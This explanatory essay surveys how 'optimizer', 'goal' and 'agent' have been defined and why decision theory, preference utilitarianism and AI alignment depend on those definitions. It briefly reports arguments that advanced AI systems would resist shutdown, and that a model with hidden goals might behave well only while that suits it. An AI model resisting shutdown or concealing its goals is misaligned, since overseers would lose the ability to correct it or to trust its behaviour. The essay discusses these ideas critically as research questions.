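# What is an optimizer? Definitions of optimization and agency, and why principles for agents depend on them

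## What do "optimizer", "goal" and "agent" mean in this debate?

An optimizer is a part of the world that steers events towards some outcomes and away from others. Most writers treat an agent as a special kind of optimizer, one that uses information to pursue goals. People are the standard example of both. These definitions don't settle whether a thermostat, a tree or a trained computer program qualifies, and researchers who have worked on the question for years still disagree. Theories of rational choice need an answer because they set out how agents should choose. Work on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, needs one because it usually assumes that such systems have goals. Little work in either field addresses which physical things are agents, or what it takes for one of them to have a goal.

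### Three uses of "optimization"

In mathematics and computer science, to optimize is to find the answer with the best score among those allowed. An objective function gives each candidate answer a score, and a feasible region determines which candidates are allowed. For example, if the task is to make (x − 3)² as small as possible and x can be any number, the answer is 3. If the feasible region contains only numbers from 5 upwards, the answer is 5.

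Engineers use "optimization" to mean improving an artefact or a process. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) gives the example of a nail factory, which its owners might judge by how many nails it makes relative to the cost of its inputs. It then describes a physical process in which a team of builders works in a sealed chamber with food, materials and a blueprint. Left alone, the builders turn the materials into a house, and if someone removes a wall during the night, they put it back the next day. They can do this without anyone writing down an objective function.

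The dispute over optimizers concerns physical steering of this kind. *Optimization*, an entry by the research group Dovetail, describes it as steering the future into a smaller region of the state space, the set of all states the system could be in. This use of the word overlaps with the mathematical one, because a computer that solves a minimization problem is also a physical object, and its memory cells end up in much the same arrangement whichever guess the program started from.

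"Optimizer" also differs in meaning from "optimized" and "optimal". Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, considers a Toyota Corolla, which contains something like 10²⁹ atoms. Almost none of the ways to arrange those atoms would make a car, so the Corolla is highly optimized. It is not optimal, since faster and more economical cars are possible. Most people also wouldn't call it an optimizer, because its designers did the optimizing that produced it.

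### The vocabulary, with three coins

Three coins in a row can illustrate most of the technical terms. A state is a complete description of the system at one moment, so the coins have eight states, from three heads (HHH) to three tails (TTT). If more heads are better, the preference ordering puts HHH first, then the three states with exactly two heads, which tie for second, and so on down to TTT. *Draft introduction to optimization* (Altair, 2023) uses the same example and adds that an ordering need not be anybody's preference. For space probes that roll into a crater, the ordering is "lower is better", and nothing in the crater represents it.

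An ordering leaves out how much better one state is than another. A utility function supplies this by giving each state a number. One function might assign 0, 1, 2 and 3 to no heads, one head, two heads and three heads, and another might assign 0, 1, 2 and 30. Both fit the same ordering, but they can rank gambles differently. Suppose an agent can have two heads for certain or an even chance of three heads or none. The expected utility of the gamble is the average of its possible utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Under the first function this is 1.5, so an agent that maximizes expected utility takes the two heads, which have a utility of 2. Under the second it is 15, so the agent takes the gamble. The scale is arbitrary, since doubling every number or adding five to each would change no choice.

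A probability measure over outcomes divides a total of 1 among them. If someone tosses three fair coins and leaves them alone, each of the eight possible states has probability 1/8, and the average number of heads is 1.5. Writers on optimization call this distribution the default distribution, because nothing has intervened. Suppose a machine can then look at the coins and turn over at most one. A policy is a rule that gives the machine's action in every situation it could observe, such as "turn over the leftmost tail, and if there is none, do nothing". This policy raises the average to 19/8, or about 2.4 heads.

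In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky proposed measuring optimizers in bits. An outcome is worth log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the default probability of doing at least that well, so each extra bit means that probability is halved. With three fair coins, where more heads is better, three heads has probability 1/8 and is worth three bits. The probability of two or more heads is 1/2, so two heads is worth one bit. Three tails is worth zero because no outcome is worse. Twenty bits correspond to roughly one chance in a million. These values depend on the default probabilities. If each coin naturally landed heads nine times in ten, three heads would be worth less than half a bit.

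None of this determines whether the machine that turns the coins is an agent, or even whether it has a goal, because one can write down an ordering, a utility function and a number of bits for coins that nobody has touched.

### Goals and the things that have them

"Goal" has at least two meanings, and much of the disagreement comes from switching between the two. A goal may be the endpoint that a process reliably reaches, or something inside the system that represents the endpoint and helps to bring it about. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, illustrates the difference with an insect's flight towards light. Philosophers of biology in the mid-twentieth century would have called this flight goal-directed. Researchers on animal minds cite it as an example of mere instinct, and contrast it with a rat finding its way out of a maze, which may involve something like beliefs and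 desires.

A goal also differs from a function. Okasha notes that it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what goal they have. Even when a behaviour has both a goal and a function, the two can differ. Some freshwater plankton move up and down each day in response to light, so one may say that their goal is a steady level of light. But natural selection probably favoured this movement for something that goes along with the light level, such as safety from predators, and that would be its function.

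The suffix in "optimizer" suggests that one part of a system moves the rest towards a target. Dovetail's *Optimizer* warns against inferring this just because the system moves towards a target, and suggests a partial test that compares two states of the system differing only in one region. If the system optimizes from one state but not the other, that is good evidence that the region is responsible for the optimization. For example, the house does not get built if the builders are removed from the sealed chamber. In a growing tree, it is much harder to find a region that optimizes the rest. Flint therefore uses "optimizing system" for the engine of optimization and the object being optimized together, and leaves open whether such a system contains an optimizer.

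### The cases that recur

The same few examples come up throughout the literature:

- A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes.
- A thermostat switches the heating on and off to keep a room near a set temperature.
- A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle that would otherwise lose it.
- A liver keeps its owner alive and so able to earn money, which invites the odd conclusion that it optimizes the owner's bank balance.
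- A tree grows towards its full size, and can sprout a new trunk after someone fells it.
- Natural selection produces well-adapted organisms without a plan.
- A chess program compares possible moves and reliably beats most opponents.

Flint credits the bottle cap and liver examples to Daniel Filan, who offered them as things that some definitions wrongly include. A wiki page, *Comparison of terms related to agency*, has a longer list. It compares about twenty cases against more than a dozen possible criteria, including searching through candidate answers, having an explicit model of the world, and continuing to succeed when the surroundings change.

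Intuitions about these cases conflict because each case has only some of the properties that go together in a person. Someone who builds a house has the finished house in mind, compares different ways of building it, corrects mistakes and brings about something that would hardly ever happen by chance. The tree recovers from damage, but nothing in it seems to compare alternatives. A chess program compares alternatives, but a single corrupted memory cell may stop it. The bottle cap serves its designer's purpose rather than one of its own. Someone who treats one of these properties as essential will find some of the cases obvious and others absurd.

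Ernest Nagel, a philosopher who defended a behavioural account of goals in the 1970s, added a condition to his definition to exclude a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl. Dovetail's researchers, in *Defining optimization*, accept that such systems optimize, though in a boring way, and are interested only in agents. Yudkowsky and Altair treat natural selection as a central case of optimization. Many biologists hold that Darwin's theory rules out any goal for evolution itself, but allow that the organisms it produces have goals. These two positions are compatible if an optimizer need not have goals in the biologists' sense, which is another reason to keep the terms distinct.

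Okasha is more sceptical, and suggests that the cases we judge to be goal-directed may have little in common beyond the reaction they provoke in us. Nagel and the biologist Ernst Mayr both treated such judgements as data for a theory to fit. But explaining how a tadpole becomes a frog does not help explain how a salmon finds its home stream, and psychologists have found that from an early age people see purpose where there is none. Okasha does not think this proves that the cases have little in common. He thinks they could still form a real class if they shared an internal mechanism, most plausibly an inner representation of the goal.

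### From torpedoes to AI

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) is the best-known early attempt to define purpose without referring to minds. According to Pickering in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. It became central to the founding of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things.

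"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" classifies objects by their inputs and outputs, not their inner structure. An object's behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy, and passive otherwise, like that of a thrown stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed to a goal, which the paper defines as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in space or time, to some other object or event. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism has a purpose in this sense, but a roulette wheel does not. Neither does a clock, because its movement doesn't tend towards any final condition, even though its makers had a purpose.

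Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted that "may be interpreted" was so vague that the definition had little practical content. They therefore marked off a narrower class of behaviour, which they called teleological, in which negative feedback keeps correcting what the object does according to its remaining distance from the goal. An amoeba following a source belongs to this class, as does a cat chasing a mouse, though the cat also predicts where the mouse will be and runs there. A snake's strike at a frog does not belong, because it is over too quickly for any signal from the frog to alter it. Feedback could also explain failures. Without enough damping, it makes a machine swing further and further past its target, and they saw the same growing swings when patients with brain damage in the cerebellum tried to lift a glass of water to their mouths.

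The feedback account defines the mechanism more precisely than the goal. The error that controls the system is its distance from "the final state interpreted as the purpose", so someone has to choose the purpose before looking for the feedback.

Later versions had related problems. Nagel required plasticity (the system can reach its goal by different routes and from different starting points) and persistence (it keeps on course despite disturbances). Mayr looked inside the system instead, and held that an evolved program guides goal-directed processes. In Okasha's assessment, no behavioural version has managed to exclude the marble, pick out a single goal for each process and allow for failure all at once. An example of failure is a salmon swimming towards a stream that has dried up and so sends back no signals. The philosopher Matthew Tugby likewise finds it hard to state the theory in terms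 of what the system would do in other circumstances without counterexamples, circularity or triviality.

Interest revived with AI. Yudkowsky wrote essays in 2008 to prepare for readers who would ask what he meant by "intelligence". He used "optimization" instead, partly because a machine that can wipe out humanity is dangerous whether or not anyone agrees to call it intelligent. The debate became more active ten years later. Filan's counterexamples appeared in August 2018, and that December Rohin Shah examined intuitions about goal-directed behaviour. In 2019 Abram Demski distinguished processes that try out and compare options from processes that steer along the one path they actually take. Flint's proposal of June 2020 focused on systems that reach a small set of configurations despite disturbances.

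This did not produce agreement. Dovetail's researchers write that the field has no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system, and that people tend to feel they "know it when they see it". Writers also disagree about what kind of thing optimization is. *Optimization* (2026), a reference entry on the forum LessWrong that Yudkowsky edited in May 2026, describes it as "a viewpoint we take on a process". Flint treats it as a physical tendency of the system.

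### What a definition should do

Five demands come up again and again, though few writers insist on all of them:

1. A definition should sort the test cases acceptably, or give a good reason to overrule intuition where it does not.
2. It should identify the goal. It must also block the trick of taking whatever happened and declaring that to have been the target.
3. It should allow for degrees, since a robot that carries a ball over obstacles seems to optimize more strongly than a slope does.
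4. Its verdict should not depend on how little the observer knows.
5. If possible, people should be able to apply it before the system runs. Someone who has trained an AI system would like to learn what it steers towards before it has steered anything.

Dovetail's researchers treat the last demand as a separate project. A definition may settle in principle whether a system optimizes without giving a practical way to find out, so they also want detection methods, which might rely on approximations.

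The demands conflict. Once optimization comes in degrees, the ball in the valley can easily count as a very weak optimizer, and anyone who wants to exclude it has to draw a line somewhere. A natural place is where talk of goals stops being useful, since gravity and the shape of the valley already explain everything the ball does. But what is useful depends on the observer, and Yudkowsky concedes in *Measuring Optimization Power* that this test is "epistemic". A sufficiently powerful mind could predict a human being as we predict the ball, by following the moving parts, without needing to mention goals. For that observer, the line that excludes the ball would exclude people too.

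A criterion that requires a search procedure in a program's code can be checked before anyone runs the program, but it is hard to see how it would apply to a tree or to natural selection. Behavioural criteria cover these cases but have odd results of their own. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) examines one such definition and finds that, without further conditions, it makes any agent goal-directed towards whatever the agent cannot influence. A mouse wandering at random would then count as pursuing cheese if it could not affect its chances of getting any.

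There is a partial proof that the properties wanted from a numerical measure of optimization conflict. In *Optimisation measures*, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023) set out six formal conditions, including that the measure should not change when someone rescales the utility function, should be zero when expected utility stays the same, and should rise when expected utility rises. They proved that any measure meeting all six is just expected utility with a particular choice of zero point and scale. They also want the measure to reveal something expected utility does not. That requirement is informal, so the proof cannot strictly rule out meeting it alongside the six conditions, but it leaves little room to do so. The one new proposal they discuss, from Scott Garrabrant, avoids the result by dropping one of the six conditions, that the optimization in a mixture of two results be the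 weighted average of the optimization in each.

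## Which principles of choice and of alignment need a definition of an optimizer?

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's proof starts from a given utility function. Theories of choice do too, and most also take for granted who is choosing, what the options are and what the chooser believes. This causes no trouble when a person picks one of two jobs, but it does when the only information available is a physical description, such as the positions of some particles or the contents of a computer's memory. Words like "agent", "option" and "preference" don't occur in such a description, so nobody can apply a principle that uses them without first specifying which parts of the description they refer to.

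### "Choose the act with the highest expected utility"

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write the expected utility of an act *a* as

EU(a) = Σⱼ P(a ↪ oⱼ; x) · U(oⱼ)

Here o₁, o₂, … are the possible outcomes, U(oⱼ) is the utility of outcome oⱼ, and x is what the agent has observed. P(a ↪ oⱼ; x) is the probability of oⱼ in the hypothetical case where the agent does *a*. To use the formula, one must already know the agent's available acts, its probabilities and its utility function. One must also know where the agent ends and its surroundings begin, since otherwise nothing counts as its act or its observation.

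*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, examines what happens to these assumptions when the agent is part of the world it acts on. It compares Alexei, who plays a video game, with Emmy, who "is playing real life". Alexei sees only the screen and acts only through the controller. For him the game is a function from button presses to pictures, and he can look for the presses that give the best result. He can hold every possible game in his head, and he needn't think about himself because he isn't in the game. Emmy is inside her environment, smaller than it and made of the same materials, with no screen or controller between them.

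Most formal models of rational agents resemble Alexei. The best known is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, which considers every computable environment and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, so none of the environments it considers could contain it.

Emmy's options are especially hard to work out. She will do only one thing, and that action is itself a fact about the world, so it is unclear what her other options consist of. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a program that knows its own source code and has to choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. If the program is certain that it will take the $10, the probability that it takes the $5 is zero. Calculating the expected utility of taking the $5 in the usual way would then require dividing by zero.

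Using logic instead of probability can make matters worse. Suppose the program searches for proofs about what each act would bring, and takes the $5 if it finds a proof that this is better and the $10 otherwise. Consider the statement "If the program takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing." If the program found a proof of this statement, it would take the $5 and get $5, so the first half would be true. The second half would also be true, because the program would not have taken the $10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So a proof of the statement would make the statement true. According to Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a program that can prove this about the statement can also prove the statement itself. This program can, so given enough time to search, it finds a proof and takes the $5.

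Demski and Garrabrant don't expect real machines to make this mistake, and people plainly don't make it. They use it to show that existing theory fails to capture something people do when they choose. The right answer seems obvious to an outside observer, who can imagine different programs in the same situation and see which earns the most. That observer has already divided the world into an agent and "the rest of the universe with a hole for the agent", and Demski and Garrabrant consider this division most of the work of finding the answer.

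The agent's beliefs raise a similar difficulty. Standard probability theory assumes that an agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, and many of its guarantees also require one of the agent's hypotheses to be true. But Emmy can't fit a complete model of the world, including herself, in her head. Having similar agents in the world makes this even harder. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that if AIXI's environment contains another AIXI, that environment is outside the set AIXI considers, so results that assume it is in the set no longer apply. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Wyeth and Hutter aim to state such failures precisely and prove that they occur, mainly for a version of AIXI that predicts both its own actions and its observations.

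A utility function is also hard to find. Everything people value seems to exist only in high-level descriptions of the world, in terms of things like tables and chairs, so their values don't directly rank arrangements of particles. An agent's parts may also have conflicting goals. And fitting a utility function to a system's behaviour doesn't show that the system has a goal, because it is too easy to do.

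The definition of an optimizer doesn't matter much for most human decisions, because the skin is a good enough boundary between a person and their environment, and people roughly agree on what someone could have done. It matters more for programs, which anyone can copy, run twice or edit while they are running.

### What counts as the same decision elsewhere?

Suppose an agent and her exact psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, both get $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. The two know they reason the same way, but neither can affect what the other does.

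Causal decision theorists judge an act by what it causes. They defect, because defecting brings an extra $1,000 whatever the twin does. Evidential decision theorists judge an act by how good it would be to learn that one had done it. They cooperate, because cooperating is strong evidence that the twin cooperates too. Functional decision theorists, who follow the logical approach that Yudkowsky and Soares defend, treat the decision as the output of a mathematical function. Both twins compute the same function, so if its output were different, both would act differently. Functional decision theorists therefore cooperate, because it is better for both twins to cooperate than for both to defect. The three theories differ only in how they interpret the arrow in the formula for expected utility.

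Functional theorists therefore have to say when two things compute the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048 because they compute the same function. If both are also pink, that is a coincidence, and replacing one with a green calculator wouldn't change the colour of the other. This distinction affects what people should do. If a lesion in an artery causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer, an evidential theorist may refuse to smoke, since smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. A functional theorist smokes, because the lesion isn't computing her decision.

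The principle thus includes an account of what an agent is. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares explain that functional theorists think of agents as instances of a decision algorithm, together with probabilities and utilities. A forum post, *notes on can you control the past*, goes further and claims that if an algorithm runs in many places, there is no additional fact about which instance is really you.

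The philosopher William MacAskill objects in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that no objective fact settles whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. If people there use the sign as we do, their calculator computes the negative of each of our answers, but if they use it the other way round, it does the same sums as ours. Examining the inside of both machines would not settle which algorithm the foreign one runs.

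MacAskill applies this to Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if she expected you to leave behind a second box containing $1,000. Functional theorists leave the $1,000 if the predictor simulated their algorithm. MacAskill argues that whether she did depends on how one interprets the simulation, so the theory doesn't determine what to choose. A defender could look for an account of physical computation that rules out strange interpretations. MacAskill agrees that this would be the best reply, but notes that on most accounts a process runs many algorithms at once. Another option is to accept that the choice of interpretation is subjective, as many people already do for starting probabilities, in which case reasonable people could disagree about it too.

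MacAskill's sliding-scale objection bears even more closely on the definition of an agent. In his example, a physical cause inclines people to take one box and also leads to money being in the box, without any predictor. Functional decision theorists would treat this like the lesion and take both boxes. If an agent instead inspected the cause and filled the box accordingly, they would presumably take one. Between these cases are agents that only partly understand what they are doing. The advice has to change from two boxes to one at some point along this scale, and MacAskill finds it implausible that a tiny physical change could make that difference. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they lack a satisfactory account of how to reason about a function having an output other than its actual one, though they regard this gap as technical, not philosophical.

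Causal decision theory's advice can also depend on who is acting, even though the theory needs only a physical act and its effects. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, defends taking both boxes when the predictor relies on statistical patterns, as a real one could. He argues that near-perfect prediction would require simulating the person's thoughts. If consciousness depends on what a system does and not on what it is made of, as functionalists hold, the simulation would be conscious and couldn't tell that it was a simulation. You might then be the simulation, in which case your choice helps cause the box to be filled, and causal decision theory favours taking only that box.

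Formal work can avoid the difficulty by stipulating how other systems depend on the agent's policy. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) defines a decision problem to include a "dependence function", which turns the agent's policy π₀ into the policy πⱼ = Fⱼ(π₀) of each system that depends on it. If Fⱼ returns π₀ unchanged, that system is in effect a copy of the agent. This makes the problems precise, but whoever writes one down chooses F, so it doesn't help someone decide whether either of two computers on a table counts as a copy of the other.

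### "Satisfy the preferences of all agents"

Preference utilitarians hold that the best outcome is the one that best satisfies everyone's preferences. niplav (2023) complains that most formulations leave out where in the world preferences are and how to identify them. Oesterheld (2015) had proposed a formal answer in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, which models the physical world as a cellular automaton. A cellular automaton consists of cells, each in one of a few states, that all update together at every time step according to a fixed rule that doesn't refer to agents.

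Oesterheld calls any finite set of cells, with their states at one moment, a structure. Every structure is a candidate for having preferences. A utility function *u* gives a number to each complete history of the world, and Bayes' theorem supplies the probability that *u* belongs to a structure *str* at time step *i*:

P(u | str@i) = P(str@i | u) · P(u) / P(str@i)

P(u) is the plausibility of the goal before anyone looks at the structure, and Oesterheld suggests making it higher for simpler goals. P(str@i | u) is the probability that a roughly rational agent would choose this structure at that moment if it wanted to maximize *u*. P(str@i) is the same probability averaged over all possible goals. An object therefore gets a high score for a goal if it serves that goal well and few other objects would serve it as well. For instance, most things don't count as wanting to increase entropy, because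 entropy increases with or without them.

Suppose, for example, that the only possible goals are keeping a room at 22.5 °C, which has a prior probability of 1%, and not caring about anything, which has a prior probability of 99%. An agent that wanted the room at 22.5 °C would choose a thermostat one time in a thousand, and an indifferent agent would do so one time in a million. The probability that the thermostat "wants" 22.5 °C is then about 91%. For a pebble, which both agents are equally likely to choose, the probability stays at 1%.

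The welfare of a structure is the average of u(h), the value of the actual history *h* under each utility function, weighted by these probabilities. The moral theory is to maximize the total over all time steps and all structures:

Σᵢ Σ_str Σᵤ P(u | str@i) · u(h)

No list of agents is needed, because Oesterheld assumes that meaningless structures receive high probabilities only for constant utility functions. These functions value every history equally, so they never affect a comparison.

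He also acknowledges that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the total. A pebble's behaviour is no evidence for any goal, so each possible goal keeps its prior probability, and with enough pebbles the total would mostly reflect whichever goals had the highest prior probabilities. The formula is impossible to compute, and applying it to the real world would require complete information about every particle. The scale of a utility function is arbitrary, but doubling it would make those preferences count twice as much in the total. Calculating P(str@i | u) seems to require a theory of what a rational agent would choose, and causal and evidential theorists disagree about that.

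Oesterheld treats "*u* is the structure's goal" and "someone who chose the structure was pursuing *u*" as the same hypothesis. This makes the calculation possible, but it implies that a bottle cap has its designer's goal.

### Do a thermostat's preferences count?

Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, considers a thermostat set to 22.5 °C in a room where someone opens the windows and lets in cold air. The feedback account of Rosenblueth and colleagues suggests that this violates the thermostat's preference, because the thermostat acts to close the gap between the actual and the set temperature. If having a goal of that kind is enough to have a preference, the principle gives a reason, perhaps a tiny one, to keep the windows shut.

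Demski and Garrabrant use a narrower definition when they discuss optimizers inside AI systems. They count an algorithm as optimization if it is natural to interpret it as doing significant computational work to find something that scores highly. A thermostat only compares two numbers and flips a switch, without searching for anything. If only optimizers in this sense have preferences, a thermostat has none, so opening the windows doesn't violate any.

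Both definitions are reasonable descriptions of goal-directed behaviour, and the moral principle gives no reason to choose one over the other. Tomasik is inclined to give the thermostat an extremely small weight. He points out that people and animals resemble very complicated thermostats, but he would probably rather see ten million thermostats thwarted than one mouse shivering for 30 seconds. He also allows that preferences below some threshold may not count at all.

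The two policies hardly differ in a single house, but small weights add up. If one thwarted thermostat counted a ten-millionth as much as the shivering mouse, a billion of them would count as much as a hundred such mice. With a threshold, any number of them would count for nothing. Tomasik raises the same worry about microscopic physical processes, which are far more numerous, though he suggests that their simplicity might reduce their weight further.

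### "Give the AI the right goal"

Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that language models do not have goals, contrary to the usual assumption about AI systems. On this account, having goals belongs to a human practice in which people make commitments and others hold them to account, and it is a mistake to project that practice onto a machine. Alignment then means designing constraints within human institutions, and no test of a model's behaviour could show otherwise, because the model's standing in that practice is what counts. This may be right about responsibility, but people who worry about misaligned AI mostly worry about the kind of steering that lets a target-seeking torpedo reach its target without any such standing.

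Heylighen (2026) starts from another definition and reaches a different diagnosis. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* traces values to living things' need to maintain themselves. Language models have no such need and take their goals from users' prompts, so on this view they have no drive of their own to survive or dominate. Heylighen concludes that the real task is to ensure that they intelligently apply the ethical values they have learned. By contrast, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) holds that researchers need to evaluate a system to find out whether it pursues goals, and which ones. Good behaviour is weak evidence of good goals, because a system with other goals might behave well when that is useful to it. Someone who agrees with Fenoglio would examine the institutions around the model, while someone who suspects a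 hidden objective would examine the model itself.

The word "right" is also a problem, because it usually means "what people want". Demski and Garrabrant compare a very capable AI system that tries to help people with an adult trying to help a toddler achieve its goals. The toddler may seem too irrational to be optimizing anything, or may want something that makes no sense given how the world works. By choosing which questions to ask, the adult could make the toddler appear to want almost anything. A system that learns what humans want must also work out which parts of the world are humans. If it relies on ordinary object recognition, it might satisfy something that only resembles a human.

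### Normative and descriptive models of agency

In *Normative vs Descriptive Models of Agency*, MacDermott (2023) separates two kinds of research that these examples combine. Normative researchers, including decision theorists, try to work out how an ideal agent would reason and choose. Descriptive researchers try to understand the agents that actually exist. Their most ambitious goal is to take a description that doesn't mention agents, such as the weights of a neural network or a cellular model of a squirrel, and identify the system's goals and world model, if it has any. This might let people check whether an AI system is aligned, or even edit its goals. Some normative researchers once hoped to build an aligned AI by hand from an understanding of ideal agency, but MacDermott thinks rapid progress in ordinary machine learning has left too little time for this.

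Altair makes a similar distinction in *My research agenda in agent foundations* and sets aside functional decision theory to work on what "optimization" and "agent" mean.

*Embedded Agency* divides its subject into four problems, all of which MacDermott counts as normative. He suggests five descriptive ones, four of which roughly match them:

| Descriptive problem | Main question | Nearest normative problem |
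|---|---|---|
| I/O channels | Which physical events count as actions and observations? | Decision theory: which implications of a choice should an agent care about? |
| Internal components | What do agents contain besides goals and world models, and how do these parts work? | Embedded world-models: how can an agent model a world larger than itself? |
| Future agents | How is an agent related to its later selves and successors, and how far do its goals carry over? | Robust delegation: how can an agent ensure that its successors share its goals? |
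| Subagents and superagents | When does an agent contain other agents, and when does a group form a single agent? | Subsystem alignment: how can an agent keep its parts from working against it? |
| Identifying agents | Which parts of the world contain agents, and can an observer read off their goals? | None |

The match is weakest for the problem of I/O channels. Someone describing a physical system has to define its actions, whereas the merits of causal and evidential reasoning are mostly a normative concern. Both kinds of researcher still need to decide which parts of the world count as the same agent, as the twins did. Preference utilitarians face the task of identifying agents when they consider a thermostat. That task is not part of normative theory, which starts with a given agent.

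The division has critics. DragonGod, a commenter, thinks theories of ideal agents will probably fail to describe the systems that matter, and would rather study intelligent systems in general, since the large models behind today's AI aren't well described as agents. Another commenter linked to a paper arguing that understanding agents is a stronger version of building one, because it requires understanding all agents rather than a single design. MacDermott replied that the two tasks need different kinds of understanding. For example, building a perfect chess program is different from summarizing how an arbitrary program plays, which a person could attempt without knowing the rules.

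## Why is having a utility function not enough?

If an optimizer is any system whose behaviour maximizes some utility function, then everything is an optimizer, so this definition can't distinguish agents from other systems. Economists and philosophers commonly define rational agents this way, using the formula for expected utility, and it can be applied without looking inside the system.

### A utility function for a rock

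Suppose an observer knows a system's entire policy, and so knows what it would do after any possible history of events. For each history *h* and action *a*, let

U(h, a) = 1 if the system would do *a* after *h*, and 0 otherwise.

The system then scores 1 at every step. No policy can do better, so the system maximizes U. A rock that lies still until something pushes it is a perfect maximizer, because U gives 1 for exactly that behavior. A robot with a random number generator wired to its motors is also a perfect maximizer, because U gives 1 for whatever the robot does, including breaking down.

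The construction needs a small change when a system's actions affect how long it keeps running. Suppose its usual behaviour ends the run after three steps, which scores 3. If departing from that behaviour at the first step would let it run for ten steps, it could score 9 by departing once. To prevent this, U can give 0 at every step after a departure.

Nobody can write down the utility function U without already knowing what the system does, so U can't be used to predict its behavior. The forum post *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* compares explaining behavior with U to explaining an event by saying that the lady down the street is a witch and did it. Dovetail's *Defining optimization* treats such trivial targets as something a good definition should clear up, not as a serious threat.

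### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Utility functions owe much of their standing to a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns an agent that compares lotteries, which are gambles with known probabilities, and it relies on four assumptions:

- **Completeness:** given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
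- **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence:** if A is better than B, it stays better when the agent mixes each of them with the same third lottery in the same proportion.

An agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if some function *u* gives a number to each outcome such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher average *u*.

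Suppose someone prefers a concert to a film, and a film to an evening at home. The scale is arbitrary, so we can set the utility of the concert at 1 and of home at 0. If she is indifferent between the film and a 70% chance of the concert, staying home otherwise, the film has a utility of 0.7. These three numbers determine her preference between any two lotteries over these outcomes. With home as the alternative in each gamble, she would choose the film over a 60% chance of the concert, and a 40% chance of the concert over a 50% chance of the film, which has an expected utility of only 0.35.

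The theorem turns a large set of preferences into a short description, but it takes the preferences as given. The question of which lottery a rock prefers has no answer unless someone decides to treat what happens to the rock as its choice. Even then, if the record of what happened contains no gambles, continuity and independence have nothing to apply to. Completeness and transitivity are easy to satisfy by ranking whatever happened above everything that didn't.

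The theorem also doesn't specify what counts as an outcome. Suppose someone picks an apple over a banana on Monday, a banana over a cherry on Tuesday and a cherry over an apple on Wednesday. These choices violate transitivity if the outcomes are kinds of fruit, but not if they are complete histories of the world, because Monday's apple and Wednesday's apple then belong to different outcomes.

### Shah's argument

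Coherence arguments try to show that an agent without consistent preferences will waste something it values. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* repeats an example from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, in which someone who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco and San Jose to Oakland spends a lot of money on taxis. Bales's *Will AI Avoid Exploitation* describes how writers generalize from such cases. They argue that if an agent doesn't maximize expected utility, someone could offer it a series of trades that leaves it with a sure loss. They add that advanced AI systems would avoid such losses, so people should expect them to behave like maximizers. Some writers then conclude that these systems would resist being shut down.

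*There are no coherence theorems* rejects the first step. None of the theorems that people cite in this debate states that agents who don't maximize expected utility are liable to choose a dominated strategy, meaning one where another available strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, shows that preferences can be represented as maximizing expected utility if and only if they meet four conditions. It has no premise about trades or losses.

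Rohin Shah's 2018 argument holds even if that first step is sound. All behaviour maximizes some utility function, and some behaviour isn't goal-directed, so maximizing a utility function doesn't make a system goal-directed. Shah's main example is the twitching robot with the random number generator. A robot that aimed to twitch as much as possible over the coming years would have reason to protect its power supply and collect spare parts, and could be dangerous. Shah's robot would do neither, though it maximizes a utility function just as well.

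Shah argues that the twitching robot could still be intelligent, because it could contain an excellent model of the world that has no influence on its motors. Nobody would want to build such a machine, but that is a fact about people and doesn't follow from any theorem about preferences. Shah thinks people are likely to build goal-directed systems, and that the case for worrying about AI should rest on reasons like this, about what people are likely to build.

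Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that the arguments still matter, since pressure towards coherence also pushes systems towards consistently making favoured outcomes more likely. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts Shah's logical point that coherence is compatible with any behaviour. Training could supply the pressure towards coherence. If developers reward a system for the results it eventually gets, going round in circles will score badly and tend to disappear. This is plausible for many AI systems, but depends on what the developers reward.

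### Limiting what utility can depend on

The trivial function works because it can depend on every detail of a history, including the system's own actions. *A simple toy coherence theorem* removes this freedom by giving value only to the final state of the world. It also assumes that the result of every action is certain.

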